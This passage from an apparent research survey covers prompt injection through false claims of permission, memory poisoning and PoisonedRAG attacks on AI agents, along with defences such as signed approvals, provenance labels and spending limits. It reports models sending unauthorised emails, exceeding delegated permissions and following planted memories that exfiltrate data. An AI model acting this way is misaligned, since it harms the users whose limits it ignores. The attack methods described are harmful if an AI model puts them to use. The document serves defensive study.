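The next test compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injection. The table shows how often each sent an email.

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, false claim | Replies allowed, neutral email | Replies allowed, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
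| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

When the user had asked only for a summary, SecAlign sent unauthorised replies to 88.2% of the emails that falsely claimed the user's permission, compared with 54.0% for the model without SecAlign training. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that this training taught the model to resist injections in their usual form, which these emails lack.

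But the false claim itself raised the rate by only 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign, because both models often replied to the neutral emails too. The experiment therefore mainly shows that these models disregard the limits of a user's request, and is weaker evidence of how readily they believe false claims of permission.

Neither Llama nor SecAlign sent anything in response to 4,300 emails containing ordinary injections written by people. However, when the user asked for a warning about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. Training SecAlign to ignore planted instructions may also have made it less likely to mention them.

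### Emails refined against the assistant

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better on the original emails, sending an unauthorised reply in 0.67% of cases, or one scenario in 150. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had an attacker model revise the emails in response to the assistant's behaviour, with up to 45 attempts per scenario, and the attack's success rate rose to 96.7%. Repetition explains only part of the increase, since the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases.

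The best of these emails also worked on other models without further changes. They succeeded 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4.

In a case that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reproduce, Sonnet 4.6 recognised the original email as a prompt injection. After reading the refined version, it reasoned that the user had "explicitly stated" the permission. It seems to have applied the rule that only the user could authorise a reply, but it mistook the attacker's words for the user's. This error is similar to the confusion over forged records.

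The test was demanding because the system prompt told the assistant to act directly whenever sending was appropriate, without drafting a reply or asking the user first. An assistant that was free to ask might have done so. An attack also counted as successful if the assistant sent any email, even a harmless confirmation.

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave later models, working as coding agents, a task they could complete only by editing a protected test file, then a message falsely claiming that someone had authorised the edit. Claude Fable 5.1 never made the edit in 20 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made it in 2 of 18 runs, both with unrestricted tools, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made it in 1 of 14, but reversed the change on its next turn. The samples are small. Nobody had refined the message against the models, so the results are more comparable to Sonnet's 0.67% than to its 96.7%.

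### Mistakes without an attacker

Assistants also exceed their permissions when nobody is trying to deceive them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 conversations in which a user lets an assistant handle one kind of request from a colleague, such as booking meetings. The colleague later asks for something else, such as forwarding a confidential file, and the assistant should check with the user.

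With no earlier exchanges in the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the new request in 29.9% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 32.2% and GPT-5.4 in 36.2%. After one to ten routine requests that the assistant had handled properly, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The models still carried out more than 90% of the permitted requests, so they had not simply become reluctant to act.

Some of the counted mistakes are debatable. In one example, Noah tells the assistant to "make or update tasks" when Lena asks, and Lena then asks it to mark a task as high priority. The researchers count this as outside the permission, but many people would call it updating a task. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also note that an attacker who shapes the early exchanges in the history may influence what the assistant later treats as normal.

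Explicit limits helped more. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email contained one request within the work the user had delegated to the assistant and one outside it. For example, a paralegal asks the assistant to update the status of a patent matter and also to tell an outside lawyer that the company accepts a contract clause. GPT-5.2 emailed the outside party in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

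### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse these failures with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy which holds that sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting. For example, a patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes these norms with five parameters: sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may be shared, such as the patient's consent.

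Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from sharing information to any action an agent takes at someone's request. The theory's parameters for the email with the false claim are as follows.

| Parameter | What the assistant has to establish | In the email to Alex |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request? | Lina Davis in finance |
| Recipient | Who receives the result? | The finance department |
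| Subject | Whose data or interests are involved? | Alex, whose expenses they are |
| Information type | What is the assistant to send or do? | Confirm the expense report |
| Transmission principle | Who or what permits it? | Lina cites a finance procedure, but Alex asked only for a summary |

Only the last row would change if the finance procedure were real and Alex had agreed to it. Other attacks in this report falsify different parameters. A forged email from Alice gives a false sender, and a false address in Bob's notes gives a false recipient.

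The theory helps a developer see what an agent needs to check, but it doesn't provide a way to check it. It also assumes that people agree on the norms, which may differ between companies and cultures. Even with all five parameters right, the agent has to judge whether the action is legitimate, and an attacker can try to influence that judgment with arguments. When the researchers told the attacker model to rely on arguments, such as the harm a delay would cause, it succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2 but rarely against Claude Sonnet 4.6. They treat this result cautiously because the attacker sometimes broke the rules by claiming that the user had agreed.

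### Why no policy can sort identical claims

Suppose an employee tells an agent to pay the expense claims that the department head has approved. An email arrives stating that the head has approved one. The agent's observation, o = (z, u), consists of verified information, z, such as the sender's address, and information it cannot verify, u, including the statement about the approval.

Now compare two situations. In the first, the head really did approve the claim. In the second, an attacker has invented the approval, but the agent sees exactly the same o. Let p be the probability that the agent pays after seeing o. Since its decision can depend only on what it sees, p is the same in both situations. It pays the false claim with probability p and blocks the honest one with probability 1 − p, so

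p + (1 − p) = 1.

The rate at which an agent acts on false claims of permission and the rate at which it rejects honest claims of this kind always add up to 100%, so at least one of them must be 50% or more. An agent that never acts on the false claims therefore never acts on the honest ones either.

Imagine that 100 such emails arrive, 95 honest and 5 false, and that the agent cannot tell them apart.

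| Chance that the agent pays | Honest claims blocked | False claims paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 0 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 5 |

The best policy depends on how much each kind of error costs. If blocking an honest claim wastes $10 of somebody's time, blocking all 100 claims costs $950. Paying them all is cheaper as long as the average false claim costs less than $190. Paying at random is never better than the cheaper of these two policies, because the total cost changes linearly with the probability of paying. The proportion of false claims may also rise above 5%, since an attacker who notices that the agent always pays will probably send more.

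The argument also applies to a human clerk who has the same emails and no way to check them, so making the model more intelligent wouldn't remove the trade-off.

The proof does not establish whether such indistinguishable pairs exist in a given system. As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state, a trusted check of whether the action is appropriate removes the ambiguity, so the theorem no longer applies to that pair. If the agent can look up the department head's decisions in the accounting system, it will find the 95 real approvals but no record of the 5 false ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents grow more autonomous. That is plausible, but it is a prediction, and the "always" in their title depends on it.

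The paper's email attacks are not clear examples of the theorem either. Alex's request for a summary reached the assistant separately from Lina's email, so a design like CaMeL would plan from that request alone and include no step that sends email. Such a design would also ignore true permissions, but an assistant that doesn't send a confirmation when asked for a summary has done nothing wrong, and Alex can ask for the confirmation afterwards. The trade-off is harder to avoid when the user's request depends on somebody else's approval, as with the expense claims.

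### Signed approvals and verified records

A digital signature can make a claim of approval verifiable. The department head signs the approval with a secret key, and software checks the signature before the agent pays. An attacker without the key can still write that the head approved the payment but cannot produce the signature.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) set two conditions for an approval to protect an agent's action. Someone who has taken control of the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action the system then carries out. Similarly, European rules for online payments already require the code that authorises a payment to be tied to the amount and the payee. A general "yes" in the agent's chat window meets neither condition.

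The approver also has to see what they are approving. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models decide whether to approve actions. When the models saw a description that trusted software had produced from the action itself, they caught 98% of the attacks, compared with 30% with an untrusted description. They also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the results don't show how carefully a human would read the description.

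Signatures help only if people use them. Suppose the department head signs 60 of the 95 real approvals and mentions the other 35 in emails or meetings. The agent can safely pay the 60, but it still can't distinguish the 35 honest unsigned claims from the 5 false ones. One in eight unsigned claims is now false, up from one in twenty, so the agent has more reason to hold back unsigned payments. To reduce the number of separate approvals, *Mandato* (2026) proposes that people sign a mandate setting out what an agent may do, which software outside the model would enforce.

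A signature also cannot show that the approver had good reasons. If the department head approves a payment because of a false receipt, the signature is still genuine.

An agent can also check a statement against verified records, but it has to give them priority over what people write. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a verified fact sheet and a customer's note labelled as unverified. In 130 requests, the fact sheet lacked one item that the rules required, so the model should have refused. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 correctly denied an insurance claim for lack of a receipt. The customer falsely replied that a receipt was attached, and Haiku approved the claim. When the same message arrived with the original request, Haiku denied the claim.

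GPT-6.1 Sol approved none of the 130 requests, but it had also helped select them. Seed-2.0-Mini accepted a forged supervisor's approval in 42.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and in 3.6% when it didn't. Telling the models that everything the customer writes is unverified reduced wrong approvals after a follow-up message to 5.2% or less for three of four model families, but it also made Haiku reject some requests even though the fact sheet confirmed the missing item.

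A label such as "unverified" can disappear when one model summarises a message for another. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash approved 6% of risky actions when a note called their authorisation unverified, and 98.5% when the note said only that they were authorised. Even without an attacker, ordinary summarising models dropped the warning in 10% to 13% of summaries. Hu recommends that software store the verification status in a separate field that stays attached to the claim.

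If a bill says an extra payment is required "per compliance policy", ARGUS, the defence by Weng and colleagues, accepts this as a reason to pay only after the agent has retrieved the policy and found that it supports the payment. When attackers who knew the whole design rewrote their texts, the attack success rate rose from 3.8% to only 5.9%. But they had just one scored attempt per case, whereas the attacker in the email experiment could keep revising.

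### Asking the user

The agent can also ask the person who supposedly gave permission. This would settle most of the email cases, because Alex knows whether Alex agreed. Asking works less well when the claim is about somebody else's approval, or when the agent asks too often.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the percentage alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, including about 17% of those who saw it early in a session and about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

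Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with the automatic check. The testers also had less to lose than they would have had on their own projects, and it is easier to say whether you approved a payment than to judge whether a command is dangerous. But if the agent asks about all 100 expense claims, the right answer is yes 95 times, so the user is likely to develop the same habit. A user who caught only 13.6% of the false claims would let through more than four of the five.

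Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that an agent should ask for approval rarely, only for actions that matter, and should describe the exact action.

### Limiting the damage of a successful deception

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) compares these attacks to social engineering, in which a fraudster manipulates someone into giving away money or information. It reproduces a 2025 email in which the attacker told ChatGPT it had "full authorization" to process employee profiles. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI writes that filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary background.

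OpenAI recommends treating an agent like a customer service employee who can give refunds. The employee's company expects some customers to lie successfully, so its software limits how much one employee can refund. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard called Safe Url. If the model is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

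*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, lists social engineering among the recurring strategies and reports broad agreement that prompt injection can be contained but not solved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends asking which powers an agent could use in response to outside text, and whether those powers have limits.

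This approach assumes the impossibility argument is correct and limits the loss from mistakes. If the agent may pay claims of up to $50 without further checks, the five false ones cost at most $250, while blocking the 95 honest ones would cost $950. Larger claims can wait for a signed approval. The agent also needs a limit on total payments, or an attacker could collect hundreds of small ones.

Some damage is difficult to prevent with a spending limit. For example, an assistant could commit the company to a contract clause by telling an outside lawyer that the company accepted it. A rule from the user that external communication needs approval should prevent this, but GPT-5.2 broke such rules in 12% of scenarios. Software that checks the recipient's address before sending could enforce the rule every time, even if an email falsely claimed that the user had given permission.

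## Planted memories that outlast the conversation

A false claim in an email usually affects only the conversation in which an assistant reads it. But an assistant with long-term memory may save the claim and act on it weeks later, when the email is no longer in its context. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text that an agent stores and later uses. PoisonedRAG describes a similar attack on a document collection, but in memory poisoning the agent usually writes the harmful entry itself.

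### How an agent saves and fetches memories

An agent's long-term memory is text that the software around the model saves and adds to later contexts. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, describe the update after each session as

M′ = F(M, C).

M is the memory before the session, M′ is the new memory, and C is everything in the session, including any web pages the agent read. The attacker can't edit M, but can put text into C and hope that F saves it in M′.

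Products differ in how they save and fetch memories. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, distinguish assistants such as ChatGPT, in which the model saves memories by calling a tool, from systems such as Mem0, in which a separate program selects what to keep from the conversation. Some systems save the exact text, and others save a summary or a lesson for next time. The simplest way to fetch memories is a sliding window, which keeps the most recent text and drops the oldest. Other systems search the stored entries for those that best match the new request, as in retrieval-augmented generation.

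Saving a text can hide where it came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a web page and saves a note about it in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent recalls the note and sends the user's data to the attacker. Nothing in the note shows that it came from a stranger's page. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents fetch memory entries without checking their origin, and that attacks on two agents had an average success rate of about 50%.

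### The Zombie Agents experiment

In February 2026, Yang and colleagues tested whether an instruction on a web page could keep controlling an agent during later, unrelated work. In the exposure phase, the agent did ordinary tasks that led it to the attacker's page. In the trigger phase, it did 20 unrelated web tasks, and they counted how often it followed the planted instruction, such as sending the conversation to the attacker. They ran the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash.

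With a sliding window, the exposure phase had three tasks. Ordinary planted instructions disappeared once newer text had filled the window. The Zombie Agents instruction also made the agent reopen the attacker's page before each action, which added a fresh copy each time, so the instruction was still in the window in every round. The attack only works while the page is online, so blocking the site would probably have ended it.

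In the test of memory that the agent searches, the store held 3,000 entries and the exposure phase had 300 tasks. The attackers surrounded the instruction with sentences about common subjects so that many requests would match it. The store ended up with about 240 copies of the instruction, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent fetched 50 entries, about 23 were malicious.

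The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent saved its history word for word, about 12% when it saved written reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it saved refined lessons. Yang and colleagues rightly say that saving reflections or lessons is not a reliable defence, but it worked much better than the three prompt-based defences they tried, which left the success rate above 60%. One of those defences marked the web page and told the model never to obey instructions in it, but left the fetched memories unmarked.

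The paper describes the danger as coming from a single exposure, but few agents would visit the same hostile page 300 times. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested a single exposure by planting an instruction in one tool result and following it through later sessions. With GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems, the agent carried out the instruction in 8% to 21% of later tasks, and in 9% to 46% after the researchers had optimised the planted text for each system. The rate was at most 5.3% in a harder test, where the tasks covered several kinds of work and the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. Even then, with one system, Memora, the attack worked at least once in 45% of runs. Agents also sometimes saved new entries that repeated the instruction, so deleting the original entry would not always have removed it.

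### InjecMEM and planted false facts

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also needs only one interaction, in which the attacker submits a message that the system records in its memory. One part of the message covers a broad subject, such as health, so that the system will retrieve the message when someone later asks about health. The other part is a short string, optimised to make the model give a chosen answer wherever it appears in a long context.

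On a system called MemoryOS, later questions on the subject retrieved the planted entry 46.5% of the time. When it was retrieved, the model gave the attacker's answer 76.6% of the time, so the attack succeeded in about 35.6% of cases. On another system, MemGPT, it succeeded in 18.1%. The retrieval rate fell as other entries accumulated, from 61.4% for the first question on the subject to 35.4% over the first 50.

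The Zombie Agents attackers needed no access to the model's internals, but the InjecMEM attackers had to optimise their string on a copy of the model. A string optimised for a 7-billion-parameter model failed completely on the 3- and 14-billion versions, although optimising on two sizes at once made it work on both. The attacker's message also has to reach a memory the victim uses, either because attacker and victim share that memory or through a compromised tool. Tian and colleagues designed the attack for systems that store the original text and did not test it on systems that rewrite everything they store.

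A planted memory can also be an ordinary false statement. In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, Sakib and Das (2026) stored false statements such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" in agents' memory, then asked the agents multiple-choice questions on machine learning, cybersecurity and networking. The agents changed 82 of 1,064 answers, or about 8%. GPT-5.4 mini changed at most 0.9% of its answers in any subject, while the older Phi3-14B changed up to 34.5%.

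A good model can answer those questions from its training, but it has no such protection when the memory is its only source, as with a user's own habits and plans. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) asked questions about a user's past conversations, such as how many Spotify playlists the user had. Adding 360 false entries, 1.2% of the total, reduced accuracy from 85% to 30%. The attacker knew the questions and used similar wording, so a false entry ranked first in every search.

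### Instructions that store facts and facts that act as instructions

A prompt injection can also inject knowledge if the assistant saves it to memory. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some websites have "Summarize with AI" buttons that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a hidden instruction to remember a claim, such as that a company called Relecloud is the best cloud provider for businesses. According to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*, dozens of companies use such buttons. The false claim stays in memory after the instruction runs and can influence later recommendations.

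A stored fact can also work as a standing instruction. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. An assistant that relies on this memory will send files to the attacker. In their tests, GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the planted memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of 200 that were meant to cause actions. Once an assistant retrieved such a memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

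### A false hotel rule in two sessions

Suppose that in March a user asks the travel assistant to compare hotels for a conference. The Harbour Hotel's page contains a hidden instruction to save a note that the user's employer requires staff to stay at the Harbour. The assistant compares the hotels properly but also saves the note. In May, the user asks for a quiet hotel in the same city. The software fetches the note, and the assistant books the Harbour.

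The user's request in March does not explain why the assistant saved the note, so this was instruction injection. The request in May does explain the booking, because an employee would want to follow the company's rules. By then the attack is knowledge injection, and it no longer contains a command that a filter could detect.

| When | Defence | What it checks | What it would find |
|---|---|---|---|
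| March, reading | Filter on incoming text | The Harbour's page | An instruction to save a note |
| March, saving | Check at the moment of writing | The new note | An ordinary company travel rule |
| March to May | Expiry | The note's age | A note up to two months old |
| March to May | User review | The list of memories | A rule the user knows is false |
| May, fetching | MIND, an intent-based filter | The note and the request | A hotel rule that fits a hotel request |
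| May, booking | Enforced provenance | The note's source | A note based on the Harbour's website |

CaMeL would help only if it treated the note as outside data. If a developer gave memories to CaMeL's planner as trusted information, the note could change the plan.

### Checks at the moment of writing

Karunanidhi's memory system screens each entry before saving it. The screening caught 83% of indirect injections in a standard test set but none of 360 false statements. A better filter of the same kind probably wouldn't help much, because the wording of a statement like "the user has 15 playlists" doesn't show whether the number is right.

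Models also differ in what they save. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, ran six models as an office assistant through 60 simulated sessions, with 150 planted items for each model. Llama 4 Maverick saved something from every planted document. The other five together saved something from 12% of the bluntly worded documents and 53% of the plainly worded ones. Caution also led GPT-6 Luna to save none of the eight genuine payment accounts that arrived in outside documents.

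### Keeping the source with each entry

A more reliable approach is to record where each entry came from when the agent saves it. Ordinary software has to do this, because a model can drop the source when it rewrites a text. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the platform's records to decide what an entry may authorise, regardless of how the entry is worded. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs each entry and records which earlier entries influenced it, so that a summary of an untrusted note can remain untrusted. The system stopped every attack in its tests and took less than a millisecond per operation, but the tests isolated the mechanism from the rest of an agent's work.

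Motwani compared showing the labels to the model with having software enforce them. When software enforced them, an untrusted entry could not cause a payment or send data until the user confirmed it. The table shows how often planted items later caused a wrong action.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
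| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were enough for four models, but a developer can't count on this continuing after a model update. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a real attacker might succeed more often, especially where the defence only showed the labels.

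With no attacker present, the agents completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user when enforcement was on, compared with 89% to 100% when it was off. The agent needed 15 genuine facts from outside documents for 105 requests, and each fact required one exchange with the user. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many different outside facts the agent uses, not on how often it uses each one.

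When the labels were only shown, the three most cautious models asked more questions. The software sometimes merged a user's answer with an untrusted entry on the same subject, which made the merged entry untrusted, so the agent asked again. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, 55 of 130 exchanges were about something the user had already supplied.

Provenance works less well as one factor in a search ranking. Karunanidhi's system ranks entries by

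score = a × similarity + b × trust,

leaving out some smaller terms. Trust is 0.7 for the user's conversations and 0 for outside text. An outside entry therefore ranks higher if its similarity is greater by more than 0.7b/a. With the original settings (a = 0.60, b = 0.15), this margin was 0.175. The planted entries had an advantage of 0.32, so the defence made no significant difference. With a = 0.45 and b = 0.35, the margin rose to 0.544 and accuracy under attack recovered from 30% to 47.5%. But when the true answers came from outside text and nobody was attacking, the new settings cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the fetched entries may be untrusted, but has not tested this.

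### Expiry and user review

In Motwani's test, untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions. This limits how long a planted memory can wait, but it also deletes useful facts. With enforcement, which included expiry, Claude Sonnet 5.5 lacked a needed detail in 2% of requests and Llama lacked one in 4%. This never happened to either model without a defence. Expiry also fails if an agent can copy an old entry into a new one with a later date, so copies have to keep the original deadline.

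A user who reviews the assistant's memories could delete the false hotel rule, but few people are likely to read such a list regularly. It is easier for the assistant to ask the user for approval when the note is about to affect a booking, and to show that the note came from the Harbour's website, but this still depends on the user's attention. When Motwani's simulated user approved half of the false entries, the attack success rate on Llama rose to 15%. The rate stayed at zero for Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku, which never tried to use an untrusted entry for such an action.

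A record of sources also makes planted memories easier to remove. When Motwani withdrew the malicious documents at the end of each run, the software could delete every planted item that had a source label. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the saved items remained. But if the labels cover whole sessions, as they did here, withdrawing one document may also delete good notes from the same session.

### MIND, a filter based on the user's intent

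*MIND* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a memory draws the agent away from the user's original request. It adds each fetched memory to the conversation, runs it through a language model, and compares the model's internal activity at that point with its activity after the original request. A small network compresses the two into 64 numbers, keeping what helps separate harmless memories from planted ones. A classifier then discards any memory that falls outside the region it has learned to treat as harmless.

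On a set of yes-or-no questions, MIND reduced the share of searches that returned a planted memory from 46.7% to 19.6%, averaged over four models. When a search did return one, it influenced the agent 33.9% of the time, down from 72.8%. In another test, where MIND also checked memories before the agent saved them, the share of attempts that stored a planted memory fell from 49.7% to 4.3%. The first test took about 23 seconds per question with or without MIND, and the second took about 3 seconds longer with it.

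MIND reduced the agents' error rate on the yes-or-no questions from 55.9% to 31.3%, but a simple filter that removes unusual-looking text did almost as well, reducing it to 31.8%. However, MIND was much better at keeping planted memories out of the context, and the filter would be of little use against plainly worded memories.

MIND needs access to a model's internal activity. For closed models, Liu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as a substitute and did not test larger substitutes. Many of the attacks also pushed the agent far from its task, for example by telling it to reverse its answer or say "I don't know". The false hotel rule would be harder to detect, because booking the hotel an employer requires is consistent with asking for a hotel.

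## PoisonedRAG, false facts planted in a document collection

A planted memory usually affects one user's assistant, but a document collection may serve thousands of people. Many companies have a chatbot that answers questions using a few passages that a search program fetches from their help pages, manuals or news archives. In the PoisonedRAG attack, someone adds passages that state a false answer to a chosen question. The passages contain no instructions, and the model repeats the false answer to anyone who asks that question.

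Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) presented *PoisonedRAG* as the first knowledge corruption attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They had posted a version of the paper in 2024, and later papers on such attacks usually compare their results with those of *PoisonedRAG*. The attacker can only add text to the collection, and cannot read the collection or query the chatbot's model. If the collection comes from Wikipedia, the attacker can edit pages before someone copies them. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that this is possible for at least 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. An attacker can also post false claims on other public websites that someone later copies into a collection, and an employee can add false claims directly to a company's internal collection.

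### Two conditions for a planted passage

Suppose a travel company's chatbot answers from a collection of hotel documents, and the owner of the Harbour Hotel wants it to tell guests that the Garden Hotel's emergency exits are locked. The search program must fetch the owner's planted passage when a guest asks about the exits, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition. The model must then give the owner's answer after reading the passage, which they call the generation condition.

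The attack works best when the planted texts meet both conditions. When they only repeated the question, the search program fetched them every time, but the attack succeeded in 3% of cases. When they contained only the false claim, the program fetched about half of them and the attack succeeded in 69% of cases. Zou and colleagues therefore gave each text one part that matched the question and another that stated the false claim, and the success rate rose to 97%.

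They derive both conditions from an optimisation problem. The attacker has M target questions, Q₁ to Q_M, and wants the answers R₁ to R_M. T is the set of texts already in the collection, and G is the set that the attacker adds. The attacker chooses G to maximise

(1/M) Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ, T ∪ G)) = Rᵢ ].

E(Qᵢ, T ∪ G) is the set of k texts in the enlarged collection that best match question Qᵢ, and the model answers from these. The term 1[...] equals 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate. It equals 0.9 if the model gives the false answer to nine of the attacker's ten questions. The planted texts G can affect the result only if E includes some of them (the retrieval condition) and the model then answers Rᵢ (the generation condition).

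The attacker can't solve this problem exactly without seeing the model and the collection. Zou and colleagues instead used passages that led a language model to give the false answer when it read them alone, assuming they would often have the same effect when mixed with genuine passages.

### Results on collections of millions of texts

The experiments used 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, three standard question sets. The first two come with document collections made from Wikipedia, and the third with one made from web pages. Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question, and the search program fetched the five best matches. The table gives the results for PaLM 2, which was a recent Google model at the time.

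| Question set | Texts in the collection | Success with planted facts | Success with planted commands | Planted facts, question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 62% | 87% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 71% | 79% |

Across eight models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Vicuna, the attack succeeded in planting false facts 88% to 99% of the time. A larger collection gave little protection, because the model reads only five passages regardless of the collection's size. With 21 million passages from Wikipedia, the attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time. Whether the attacker knew the internals of the search program also made little difference.

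The planted commands told the model which answer to give. They succeeded less often than the planted facts, partly because the search program fetched fewer of them. On Natural Questions, it fetched about 96% of the planted facts and 73% of the commands. On HotpotQA, it fetched nearly all of both, and their success rates differed by only six percentage points. So these results don't show that the models of that time were more susceptible to false facts than to commands.

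The attack was also hard to notice from outside. The planted facts did not change the answer to any of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted. A company that tested its chatbot with ordinary questions would probably have seen nothing wrong.

Agents were less vulnerable. When an agent chose its own searches over several steps, the attack succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO. This may be because the agent's searches matched the attacker's question less closely.

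### Five fetched passages

Suppose a guest asks whether the Garden's emergency exits work, and the search program fetches five passages. If the owner of the Harbour planted all five, the model receives no evidence against the false report. If the owner planted three, the other two may include a genuine inspection record. If the owner planted one, the other four are genuine.

The technical report *PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2024) gives attack success rates on Natural Questions of 100% with five planted passages, 84% with three and 48% with one.

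A single planted passage can succeed partly because the genuine passages retrieved with it often don't answer the question. If all four genuine passages gave the right answer and the model went by the majority, the planted one would rarely succeed. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the five best matches for 50 of these questions, without an attack, and found that for most questions fewer than three of the five were relevant. In the hotel example, the four genuine passages might be an inspection record, a breakfast menu, a price list and directions from the station, in which case only the inspection record would offer a competing answer to the false report.

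These rates also explain the overall result. The search program fetched on average 4.8 of the five planted passages. If it fetched all five for 80% of the questions and four for the rest, and four planted passages succeed 90% of the time, the expected rate is

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 90% = 98%,

which is close to the measured 97%.

Some attacks failed even when every fetched passage was false. In one case, a planted passage about a chemical ion mentioned its correct name before giving the false one, and GPT-3.5 answered with the correct name. The scoring also counted some failed attacks as successes, because it accepted any answer that contained the attacker's words. It counted a success when GPT-4 wrote that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe and that Andrew Lloyd Webber composed it in ours. When people checked the answers, the attack's success rate against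 GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

### Why the first defences did little

Zou and colleagues first tried rewording the user's question before the search, because their planted passages repeated the question's original wording. This lowered the success rate by 6 to 12 percentage points. These search programs compare meanings, so a passage about locked emergency exits still matches a question about whether the fire doors open.

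The PoisonedRAG paper also tested a filter based on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text's wording is to a language model. Garbled text has high perplexity, but the false claims read like ordinary prose because GPT-4 had written them. A filter strict enough to catch most of them would also have removed a large share of the genuine texts. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently.

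Fetching more passages helped most. With 50 passages instead of five, at most a tenth of them could be planted, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. But the model has to read ten times as much text for every question, and an attacker can respond by planting more passages.

More elaborate RAG systems check whether each fetched passage is relevant before using it. The attack still succeeded 73% to 87% of the time against two of them, Self-RAG and CRAG. A false report about the exits is highly relevant to a question about the exits, so it can pass a relevance check.

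### Attacks that need one passage

Planting five passages for every question takes work and increases the risk of discovery. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only one passage per question, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions was 52% to 69% across four GPT models. A planted command had a higher success rate with each model, ranging from 67% to 85%. Newer models follow far fewer planted commands, so the results might well be different today.

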